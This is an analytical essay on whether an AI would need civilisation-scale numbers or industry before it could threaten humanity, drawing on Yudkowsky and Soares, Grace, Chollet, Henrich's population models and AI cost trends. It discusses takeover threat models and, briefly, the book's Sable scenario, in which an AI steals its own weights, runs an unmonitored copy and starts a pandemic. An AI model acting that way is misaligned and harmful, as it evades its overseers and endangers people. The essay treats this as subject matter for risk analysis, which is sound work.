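# Must an AI grow into a whole civilisation before it is dangerous?

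## The question and the two answers

Some researchers think a future AI could escape human control and kill or permanently subordinate humanity. A common reply is that this overestimates what one machine could do. No human, however clever, has conquered the world alone. Conquest takes armies, farms, foundries and millions of people doing different jobs, so an AI would presumably have to grow into something similar before it became dangerous.

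Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject that reply. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that humanity will die out if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. They answer objections in an online supplement, which includes an entry called *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* under *Resources for Chapter 6*. There they write that the hard part with computers is getting a machine to solve a problem at all, and that solving many problems quickly comes soon after.

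### How companies train and run a model

The dispute depends on how AI models are made and run. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, that engineers make a language model by arranging billions of numbers into repetitive mathematical structures. They then run an optimisation algorithm that adjusts the numbers as it processes trillions of words. This process, called training, takes months and produces a fixed set of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model behaves. Inference means running the finished model to do work. A model processes text in tokens, units a little shorter than an English word.

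An instance is one running copy of a trained model. A company can run many instances from the same stored weights. An agent is an instance, or a few working as one, that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. For AI, headcount means the number of instances running at once.

Training an AI model is a large one-off expense, and the developer still has the computers afterwards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a developer could use the same resources to run millions of instances of the model, each working on its own task at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A person, by contrast, takes about twenty years to reach adulthood and cannot be copied.

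### The argument step by step

Put in order, the entry by Yudkowsky and Soares comes to this:

1. The idea that taking over the world requires a civilisation comes from experience with humans. It may not carry over to AIs, which work differently.
2. One AI may be dramatically more capable than any human, so an instance need not be comparable to a person.
3. Computers pass quickly from doing a thing at all to doing it in bulk and faster than people. Calculators are the main example. For speech recognition, video processing and real-time 3D graphics there were years when only the highest-end computers would do, but not many such years.
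4. Raising a human takes decades. Whoever has one trained AI can copy it at once, already "adult", onto every available computer at minimal expense.
5. A company that releases a model and starts enough instances to meet demand already runs something like a small civilisation's worth of minds (the authors guess at about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 in August 2025). These fleets do not act in harmony, though companies do use groups of parallel agents when they want the best performance at any price.
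6. Little time will therefore separate the point at which AIs could take over if they had a million instances from the point at which they have a million instances running.
7. An AI can borrow human infrastructure. It can use existing robots to build better robot factories, and existing DNA-synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it is self-sufficient.

These steps mix two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that large scale is unnecessary, since a single AI or a handful of instances could be enough. The second is that an AI would reach large scale quickly if it needed to.

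Only the first two steps bear on whether scale is necessary, and they show little. They remove a reason for thinking it is and raise the possibility that one AI could be dangerous without it. Most of the detail, from calculators to company fleets, concerns speed. The clearest example is the million-instance step, which starts from an AI that could take over with a million instances and would be just as sound if a single instance could never threaten anyone.

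Yudkowsky and Soares believe that an AI does not need scale to be dangerous. Their fallback argument is that it could scale quickly. In a note to the entry, they write that large numbers of instances should not be hard to come by if, "contrary to our best guess", numbers turn out to matter.

The fallback also has weaknesses. Running a million instances does not mean that they cooperate, as the authors concede about today's fleets. They also write that an AI population could grow in minutes by an amount that takes humans centuries, but this holds only until the existing computers are all in use. After that, as they acknowledge, more computers arrive "at the speed of industry".

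The claim that scale is unnecessary gets much of its force from the definition of superintelligence. Kraus quotes two definitions from the book. One is an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and the other, which sets a higher bar, is an AI "smarter than humanity collectively". An AI over the higher bar needs no civilisation behind it because it out-thinks one by definition, but the definition cannot show that a single instance would ever become that capable. Below that bar, the book's argument relies on the AI reaching scale quickly. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, reports the book's view that even an AI akin to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity. Its listed advantages are that it can make many copies of itself, all coordinated toward one goal, and that the copies think faster and never rest.

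### Three ways to be superintelligent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a distinction in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* that helps to separate the claims. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out three forms:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better.
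- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, as humans can carry out tasks that other animals cannot.

According to *Collective superintelligence*, an entry in an online reference work, Bostrom counts a group as superintelligent only if it vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. No existing company meets this standard, but companies do well at work that divides into human-sized pieces. *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. Other work is harder to divide. According to the reading-group guide, someone who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side will find it only a bit sooner than one.

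If an AI can be dangerous without many copies, it is because a single instance thinks much better than humans, or much faster, or both. Many copies could instead form a collective superintelligence. Bostrom thought that these three forms of superintelligence (quality, speed and collective) differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually produce the others. Many ordinary copies might do the research that leads to a quality superintelligence, and a single quality superintelligence might fill a data centre with copies of itself. The two answers can therefore describe stages of the same history, though it is still disputed which stage comes first and whether the danger begins before there are many copies.

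### The case that society comes first

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued against the idea that a lone superhuman AI would be dangerous. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can get drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantages came from the accumulated and shared intelligence of everyone who lived between them. He also has banks, the internet and millions of other people to coordinate with.

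On this account, an AI twice as clever as any human could buy more of the technology that everyone else uses, but its technology would not be twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. Grace writes that expecting better weapons from one entity somewhat smarter than a person is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand. Grace concludes that a more intelligent entity will probably not achieve what whole societies achieve unless it is "a society-scale entity".

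Others draw a similar conclusion from history. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new social unit rather than a better individual brain. Their examples include primate groups, language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could run a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of humans interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and they call the idea of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, prefer to speak of power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They argue that modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors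 but have far more power because of technology. Narayanan and Kapoor add that any AI would face humans who have AI of their own.

The historical pattern covers only creatures that could not copy a finished mind, so it is weak evidence about ones that can. Grace's argument is stronger, but it concerns AIs somewhat above human level, where the gap between outperforming every individual human and outperforming humanity as a whole is widest. It hardly applies to a system that has already closed that gap. Grace also accepts that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, and that a group of AIs more capable together than a large number of people could make great progress. This leaves the claim that AIs could scale up quickly mostly intact. But Grace objects that a person's power also depends on being employed, paid, listened to and protected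 by law, and that humans may decline to extend any of that to machines.

Grace makes one more exception, for fields where results depend on the few most capable people. If several humans can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9 but none can solve a 10, the first AI to solve a 10 is only slightly better than the best human, yet it can solve a problem that no human can. This example applies less well to projects like the Manhattan Project, which also needed physical materials such as uranium.

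### What "civilisation" and "dangerous" cover

People who disagree about whether an AI needs a civilisation often mean different things by the word. Some mean a large population, which copying an AI can produce very quickly. Others mean accumulated knowledge and the division of labour that puts it to use. Training on human writing supplies part of that knowledge, but Grace points out that people also learn by copying habits and by inheriting artefacts such as factories, whose owners may not know everything that went into them. A million identical copies of an AI have no division of labour until something organises them.

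Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* for AI systems joined to factories, mines, chip plants and the robots to operate them, so that they need no physical or mental work from people. Physical industry of that kind can't be copied like a file, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not say that it can. They answer that an AI can rely on human industry until it has its own.

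"Dangerous" also covers a range of outcomes. An AI could do great damage, for instance by causing a pandemic, and leave survivors who rebuild and still decide what happens next. Humans would permanently lose control only if they were all dead or had no realistic way of regaining that power. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on distinguishing a recoverable disaster from a permanent one. Human populations are scattered and some people adapt, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that AIs well short of superintelligence can be hard to control when people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions.

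An AI may need different amounts of civilisation to reach the two levels of danger. In the book's three-chapter story, as Kraus retells it, an AI called Sable does great damage before it has any industry of its own. It steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It later becomes a true superintelligence, invents microscopic self-replicating factories and covers the Earth with power plants.

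### Warning time

The question matters in practice largely because it affects how much warning people would get. If an AI must reach a great scale before it can do irreversible harm, people can watch it grow and step in. Mines and chip plants that ran without humans would be hard to miss. The number of AI instances is a poorer warning sign, because companies add instances to serve customers, and a rise from one million to ten million looks the same from outside whether or not the instances have begun to act together. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, that AIs with merely human abilities could defeat humanity by numbers. He expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. Civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs, yet people still start fighting quickly once they see a chance to coordinate and succeed.

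If scale is unnecessary, a new model can be dangerous before anything changes outside the developer's data centre. The tests that matter are therefore the ones the developer runs during training and before anyone uses the model. Kraus doubts that the change would be so abrupt, and says Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones past the point of no return. Kraus adds that there could be billions of other capable agents in a full superintelligence's way by the time it appeared. This is similar to the economist Robin Hanson's objection that one small system would have to outgrow everyone else combined.

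If an AI must reach a large scale to be dangerous but can do so quickly, the warning will be short. Where the computers are already in place, it will last about as long as it takes to start the instances, so a government that waits for their number to rise will act too late.

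## Why humans need a civilisation, and whether an AI would

Whether an AI needs a civilisation depends partly on why humans need one. One person alone can make very little. Some anthropologists explain this with the idea of the collective brain, which holds that human technical ability lies more in large, connected populations that accumulate knowledge than in single minds. Machines could escape this dependence on large populations if it exists because people die and are bad at copying one another, but not if it exists because new knowledge takes a lot of trial and error whoever is looking for it.

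### How a population keeps a skill

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. Everyone in a population practises some skill, such as making fishing nets, and some are better at it than others. Learners try to copy the best net-maker. Most end up worse than the expert, because they see only what the expert does and have to guess at the know-how behind it. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment, and the next learners copy the best of those few.

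In a small group it can easily happen that no learner matches the old expert. The next generation then copies somebody slightly worse, and the skill decays. A large group is more likely to contain someone who does better. Henrich's formula for the change in average skill from one generation to the next is:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners in contact with one another, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. The average improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577).

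Hard skills therefore need many more people than easy ones. If α is six times β, about 230 learners are enough to sustain the skill. At eight times it takes about 1,700, and at nine about 4,550. When a population falls from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with a ratio of eight starts to decay even though nobody has become less intelligent, while a skill with a ratio of six keeps improving, but more slowly.

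Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas covered the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, there were perhaps 4,000 Tasmanians, with a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. After that, the bone tools disappear. Stone tools improved a little over the same period, as the model predicts for simpler skills.

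Henrich thinks climate is a poor explanation for the Tasmanians' simpler equipment, because the foragers of Tierra del Fuego lived somewhere at least as cold and were far better equipped. They made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven different tools. Their population was at least twice that of the Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

### Do larger populations have better tools?

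In 2010 the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd tested whether larger populations have more complex tools by comparing the fishing gear that ten groups of Pacific islanders used at the time of Western contact. In their scoring, as the science writer Matt Ridley describes it, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one unit, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16, one for each working part. The larger populations (Hawaii had 275,000 people) had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern among 40 farming and herding peoples.

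Ten island groups are a small sample, and islands differ in more than population, so other researchers ran experiments. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had 366 male students play a computer game over 15 rounds, in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 (Science News Explores, *Bigger groups make better tools*). Players saw how to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net, then copied the designs or tried to improve them. The larger groups produced more effective designs, according to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* (2013). But Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that the larger groups had done worse.

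Later experiments also disagree. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, gave people half-finished jigsaw puzzles from the previous "generation" of players. Those who saw three puzzles solved more pieces as the generations went by, while those who saw only one did not. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found the opposite with paper aeroplanes. Flight distances improved when each person had one earlier plane to copy, but not when they had two or four. The experimenters suspect that the extra planes overloaded people's working memory. If so, the result reflects the limits of human memory more than the effect of population size, and a machine might not share those limits.

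Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made the broadest criticism in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They object that Henrich's learners always copy the single best person, whereas children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In their simulations, population size and skill are not linked when people learn only from their parents, or when they copy whatever is most common. They also dispute the Tasmanian story. Bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making baskets and seaworthy canoes, which are harder to make.

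Vaesen and colleagues then looked for studies that had tested population against at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of running out of food. Of the eight they found, two supported the population hypothesis, including Kline and Boyd's, and six did not. Specialisation, which larger societies make possible, could also explain the two supporting results. A full-time blacksmith gets more practice than someone who must also fish and build, and that alone could produce better tools.

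Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out in their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the 2004 paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If people copy the best practitioner only some of the time, skills change more slowly, but the population needed to keep them stays the same. The link between population size and skills disappears only if nobody ever copies anyone more successful than their parents, which is hardly plausible. Henrich and colleagues also say that the theory concerns the number of people who share information, which a census of one tribe does not measure. This is fair, but it shows only that the negative studies tested the theory badly and doesn't support the theory itself.

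Population size is therefore a doubtful predictor of how good a society's technology is. The dispute is mostly not about the other half of the collective brain idea, which is that people depend on inherited knowledge. Nobody in the dispute thinks a person could work out canoes, nets and barbed spears alone in one lifetime. This dependence, more than any particular population size, is what an AI would have to escape or make up for.

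### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, applied similar reasoning to machines in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, an AI slightly better than humans designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and AIs soon far surpass human ability.

Chollet thinks most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation. The brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an upbringing, tools, books and other people. He points out that children who grow up in the wild never learn to speak, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve its biggest problems. He expects civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, through the work of countless people over a long time, and thinks a single AI will be no more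 able to create its successor than a single person is.

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers Chollet point by point. It claims only that Chollet's arguments fail to rule out an intelligence explosion, and does not try to prove that one will happen.

One of those arguments relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Chollet concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky answers that the real world contains only some of those problems, and that some methods can exploit a wider range of its regularities than others. For example, a program that predicts coin tosses by always giving heads a 73% chance does well only on a coin with roughly that bias. Laplace's rule, which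 gives heads a chance of (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) after h heads and t tails, gets close to the right answer for any bias within a few hundred tosses. A person will also notice if heads and tails alternate, a pattern Laplace's rule can't account for. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent one method from being more general than another in practice, and humans, who have walked on the Moon, are more general than octopuses.

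Yudkowsky compares the development of children who grow up in the wild with the development of sight. The visual parts of the brain develop badly in the dark, but nobody infers that the ability to see was stored in the light. Light and other people were both reliably present as our brains evolved, so there was no selection for brains that could develop normally without them. This is a good answer, but it leaves open how much of an adult's ability comes from other people. The anthropological evidence suggests that much of our practical skill does.

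Yudkowsky argues that geniuses are not very different from anyone else. Einstein did not have a brain a hundred times the normal size, or one that ran ten thousand times faster. He also could not have had much mental machinery that other people lack, because a complex adaptation needs many genes working together, and sexual reproduction breaks up rare combinations. The range from an average person to Einstein therefore covers a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so the modest power of geniuses is weak evidence about a mind well outside the human range.

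#### What the chimpanzees are meant to show

Yudkowsky replies that a chimpanzee's intelligence also depends on its body, surroundings and group, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees. He asks why this dependence would make superhuman intelligence impossible when it did not rule out humans. The smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, and anyone who had judged the limits of intelligence from that would have been wrong about humans. He also cites the fossil record, which shows that human ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years. This suggests that additional brain tissue became more and more useful over that time.

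This argument works well against the word "impossible" in Chollet's title. It is less useful for working out what one superhuman mind could do by itself, because humans are better than chimpanzees at solving problems and also much better at learning from each other. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello's view that people can copy so accurately because they grasp what another person is attending to and trying to do. Perhaps the larger brain helped mainly by making culture possible. People had roughly modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a rocket, so the brain was necessary but far from sufficient. A mind as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees might also need a long time to accumulate what it needed, though it would start with everything humans have written down.

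#### Go, chess and the speed of science

Yudkowsky's best example of a machine that did without civilisation is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Humans had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations. AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days and became far better than any person. No human could have done that alone, so a lone machine does not necessarily share a lone human's limits. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system could not surpass humans in the same way at reasoning or scientific investigation.

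An AI may not be able to learn science by practising on its own, as a program can learn Go. Go has exact rules that determine who won, and a program can play as many games as its computers allow. Mathematics and programming are fairly similar, since a computer can check a proof or run a piece of code. Medicine is different because nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body, and finding out whether a treatment works means giving it to someone and waiting.

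In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a single game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum led by four strong players. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human brains combine badly, because people can only exchange ideas through slow speech and writing. That seems right, and it counts against the view that enough ordinary minds will always beat one better mind. But Kasparov had spent years studying other people's games. The match is therefore evidence that a better mind may not need large numbers, but it doesn't show that such a mind could do without a civilisation's knowledge.

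Chollet's remaining argument is that science has advanced at a steady pace despite far more people and better tools, because bottlenecks appear whenever one part of a system improves. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially. It has, but that growth came from the whole of civilisation, as Chollet would expect. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet about the recent history of science, but blames human bureaucracy, which a single AI would not have. He gives no evidence that bureaucracy is the main cause.

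Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have to run their experiments on ordinary computers. Progress might then be only 50 times faster. That is still an enormous speedup, and it would make it hard to maintain, as Chollet does, that human brains are no bottleneck at all. But the estimate also implies that most of the extra thinking would be wasted while the researchers waited for results.

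Chollet argues that a lone mind could not outdo civilisation. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky says it hardly matters whether a system is one agent or a hundred, provided that it pursues its goals coherently. He defends the possibility of a machine that outdoes civilisation, but doesn't settle whether it would be one instance or many.

### Intelligence as a social product

Several recent authors have revived the idea that intelligence belongs to groups. Evans and colleagues, who expect the next leap in intelligence to be social, draw their argument from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. They found that two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, improve not only because they think for longer but also because their written reasoning comes to resemble a conversation, in which different viewpoints question and check each other. When the researchers strengthened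 this pattern, accuracy on hard problems rose. The conversations emerged when developers rewarded correct answers, although nobody had trained the models to hold them.

This is decent evidence that arguing helps with reasoning, even for a machine. But it is an odd reason to think that an AI needs a society, because a single instance produced all the voices. Evans and colleagues add that an agent can split into copies, give them parts of a task and combine the results. People can measure whether a team of copies does better than one instance, and the answer may vary with the task.

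In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, makes the more demanding claim that any general intelligence needs 23 things, and argues that progress on one will not deliver the others. Two of them are cultural transmission and participation in institutions. Bakshi writes that language models have the products of human culture but take no part in the process that creates them. A model can read every published judgment of a court, but it has never decided a dispute or written an opinion that later judges cited, narrowed or overruled.

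In Bakshi's account, institutions also do some of the thinking. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, for example, studied navigation on ships and found that the crew, their instruments and their procedures together, rather than any one person, often work out where the ship is. Bakshi concludes that a system outside such structures lacks part of what lets humans solve problems on the scale of a civilisation.

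Bakshi acknowledges the limits of this argument. Humans are the only example of general intelligence that anyone can study, so it is hard to distinguish what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have. Bakshi also accepts that it is harder to show that an AI must take part in cultural transmission than that it must have the results, and leaves open whether an AI without institutions would be insufficient or "merely incomplete". An incomplete AI could still be dangerous, because an AI does not have to be a good judge or a proper subject of the law to cause a catastrophe. The distinction between having culture and taking part in it may also be less clear than Bakshi suggests. If researchers build on a result that an AI found, and the next model trains on their papers, the AI has contributed to cultural transmission.

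The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, goes further and says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports that in a November 2025 talk, Weyl gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because all of them can do things that individuals cannot. Weyl is using the word in a different sense from Bostrom, whose stricter definition excludes any existing company. Weyl cares about whether a system monitors itself and responds to what it learns, and worries that engineers who separate AI from people also cut it off from the feedback that keeps it stable, which makes it more dangerous and less useful.

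If Weyl is right that civilisation is already a superintelligence, an AI that turned against humanity would face a formidable opponent. But Weyl's own example of such a system, a Japanese method of running factories called Kaizen, also shows a human weakness. Managers gave each worker carefully chosen information about the rest of the production process, and the workers used it to improve their own part. Managers had to be selective because, as Weyl put it, nobody can teach every line worker everything about making a car. A company could come much closer to teaching an AI everything, and every copy would then have the same knowledge.

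### What an AI inherits and what it lacks

In Henrich's model, people need a large population to maintain complex skills because they copy one another imperfectly. A company can copy an AI model exactly, so α (the average loss in copying) and β (the variation between copies) are both zero, and a skill can survive in a single copy for as long as someone keeps the file. An AI therefore could not lose its skills the way Henrich believes the Tasmanians did.

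An AI would not gain skill that way either. In the formula, differences between copies drive improvement, so if β is zero the average skill stays the same, whether there are ten copies or ten million. For an AI to improve, instances must try different things, find out which worked and keep the result. Variety is easy to get, since models give different answers when asked the same question twice, but keeping the result takes more effort. An instance runs on fixed weights, so what it discovers is lost unless it leaves notes for others or somebody uses the discovery in training.

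Training also removes much of the need to divide knowledge among specialists. Chollet observes that as science grows, researchers spend longer studying and specialise more narrowly. Yudkowsky replies that this happens because human brains are small and each new person has to start from nothing. A language model is trained on chemistry, law and software manuals, and every instance starts with that knowledge. People would still want many instances to do many jobs at once, but no instance would be limited to learning one trade.

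All of this took a civilisation to produce. Evans and colleagues describe a model's parameters as a "compressed residue" of human communication, and that residue would not exist without the billions of people who wrote things down. Chollet is right that no machine would reach human knowledge from nothing in any reasonable time, but a machine that begins with most of what humans have written does not need to repeat the work that produced it.

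Knowledge that people never wrote down is harder for an AI to inherit. Henrich points out that even a learner who watches an expert gets incomplete information. The Fuegian arrow-maker had to straighten gnarled wood and fix feathers to the shaft, and small errors in either step ruined the arrow. A written description would leave out even more than a demonstration. Modern laboratories and factories presumably depend on many such skills, so a model that has read about a procedure may still be unable to carry it out or tell a technician why it keeps failing.

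Some of that skill can become training data. Bakshi mentions OpenVLA and pi-0, two robot-control models trained partly on recordings of real robots at work. Bakshi sees this as a real advance, but one that adds movement to concepts still drawn mostly from internet text and pictures. Someone also has to make recordings for each kind of task. An AI could instead pay or persuade people who already have the skill to help, but then it would be relying on human civilisation rather than replacing it.

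A model also cannot inherit knowledge that nobody has yet. An AI can add to human knowledge with little outside help where a computer can check the answer, as with code or proofs. In other fields it needs experiments. Yudkowsky warns against sliding from "some experience is necessary" to "so much is necessary that it slows everything down", and a better scientist would certainly waste fewer experiments. Nobody knows how many fewer, and the number probably differs a good deal between fields. To learn something new about living cells, an AI would still have to grow some and wait, or get a laboratory to do it.

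## From a first success to cheap mass use

Exact copying lets an AI keep a skill, but the skill may still be expensive to use. The fallback argument in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* works only if the skill quickly becomes cheap to use. Yudkowsky and Soares support this claim mainly with examples from the history of computing.

A first success means the first time any computer system performs a given task, however much it costs. Wide use may take longer, because the price has to fall, the system has to become reliable enough that nobody needs to check every result, and people have to build or buy enough of it. For the same task, one of these steps can take much longer than another. For example, people could afford dictation software for years before most of them trusted it to write a letter accurately.

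### How fast the price falls

If the price of a task falls by the same factor r every year, then after t years it is:

cost after t years = starting cost / r^t

A task that costs $1 million at first costs about $5,900 after two years if the cost falls by a factor of 13 each year, and $62,500 if it falls by a factor of 4. A thousandfold drop takes about 2.7 years at the faster rate and 5 years at the slower one.

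The figure of 13 comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a fixed score on each of five benchmark tests in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Across the five tests, the price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which compounds to about 13-fold a year. The price fell faster in mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold a year, and more slowly in games, by 7- to 10-fold.

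The price decline also slows over time. Just after a model first reaches a given score, the price of that score falls about 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. If the slowdown between those points is steady, the $1 million task costs about $2,800 after two years. The next hundredfold drop takes another three years, even if the decline slows no further. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

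An AI running on computers it controlled would not pay anyone's premium, so the amount of computing a task needs is a better guide to what it could do than the price customers pay. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least 4-fold a year. Each year, better chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computing needed to about a third. At a 4-fold annual fall, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

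Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared list prices per token for models of similar capability between January 2025 and July 2026 and found that they fell only about 40% a year, which makes r about 1.7. Part of the gap arises because Zhu measured price per token, which leaves out any saving from newer models answering the same question in fewer tokens.

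| Estimate | What gets cheaper | r | $1 million task after 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Reaching a benchmark score | 13 | $5,900 | $35 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Reaching a benchmark score | 5 to 10 | $10,000 to $40,000 | $100 to $1,600 |
| Genewein and colleagues | Computing for a fixed workload | 4 | $62,500 | $3,900 |
| Zhu | A token at equal capability | 1.7 | $360,000 | $130,000 |

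The last row assumes that the task keeps using the same number of tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. But Zhu had data on only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's dataset, and accepts that this data cannot be used to test Epoch AI's rate.

Zhu found that the price of a given capability fell in steps, as companies released new models, and that individual models barely got cheaper after their release. Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall at all between January and July 2026. Epoch AI's own data are similarly uneven. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

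The decline therefore depends on an industry that keeps training new models and making better chips. An AI that had stolen its own weights and gone into hiding would become much cheaper to run only if it used other people's improvements or found its own.

How soon mass use follows a first success also depends on how the developer achieved it. A developer can train a better model or let an existing one think for much longer. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the developer has to pay for longer thinking at every use, but can spread the cost of training over all uses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* largely accepts this but argues that the burden may be short-lived, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Even so, it would be some years before a model that needs $1 million of thinking for each answer could give a million answers.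 A newly trained model that needs only a few dollars of thinking for each can start giving them on the day of its release.

Lower costs also spread an ability to people outside the big companies. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less on several tests. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so its developer cannot control how many copies are running.

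### Calculators, chess, Go and speech

The supplement's main example, the calculator, fits the claim less well than it seems to. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, could do about 5,000 additions a second in 1945, so the first success was already faster than any human. Mass use took much longer, as pocket-sized calculators didn't reach shops until around 1970, and Hewlett-Packard's first scientific model still cost $395 in 1972.

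Chess programs took about a decade to go from beating the world champion on special hardware to playing at a similar level on ordinary devices. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a machine with 480 special chess chips, beat world champion Garry Kasparov. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a PC, beat Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, and by 2009 a phone could play at grandmaster level. The same change happened faster in Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo used 48 of Google's specialised chips to beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Nineteen months later AlphaGo Zero was much stronger and ran on four of those chips. By the end of the decade, people could download a superhuman Go program free and run it at home.

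The lag between first success and mass use in speech recognition depends almost entirely on what counts as the task. In 1952 Bell Labs built a machine that could recognise digits spoken by someone whose voice it had been adjusted to. Home computer software that could take dictation at normal speaking speed arrived 45 years later, in 1997. If the task is instead to transcribe a telephone conversation as accurately as a professional, Microsoft researchers first managed it in 2016, on a standard set of recordings. By then a great many people already had less accurate speech recognition on their phones, so mass use came before the first success. "There weren't very many such years" is a fair description only of the second case.

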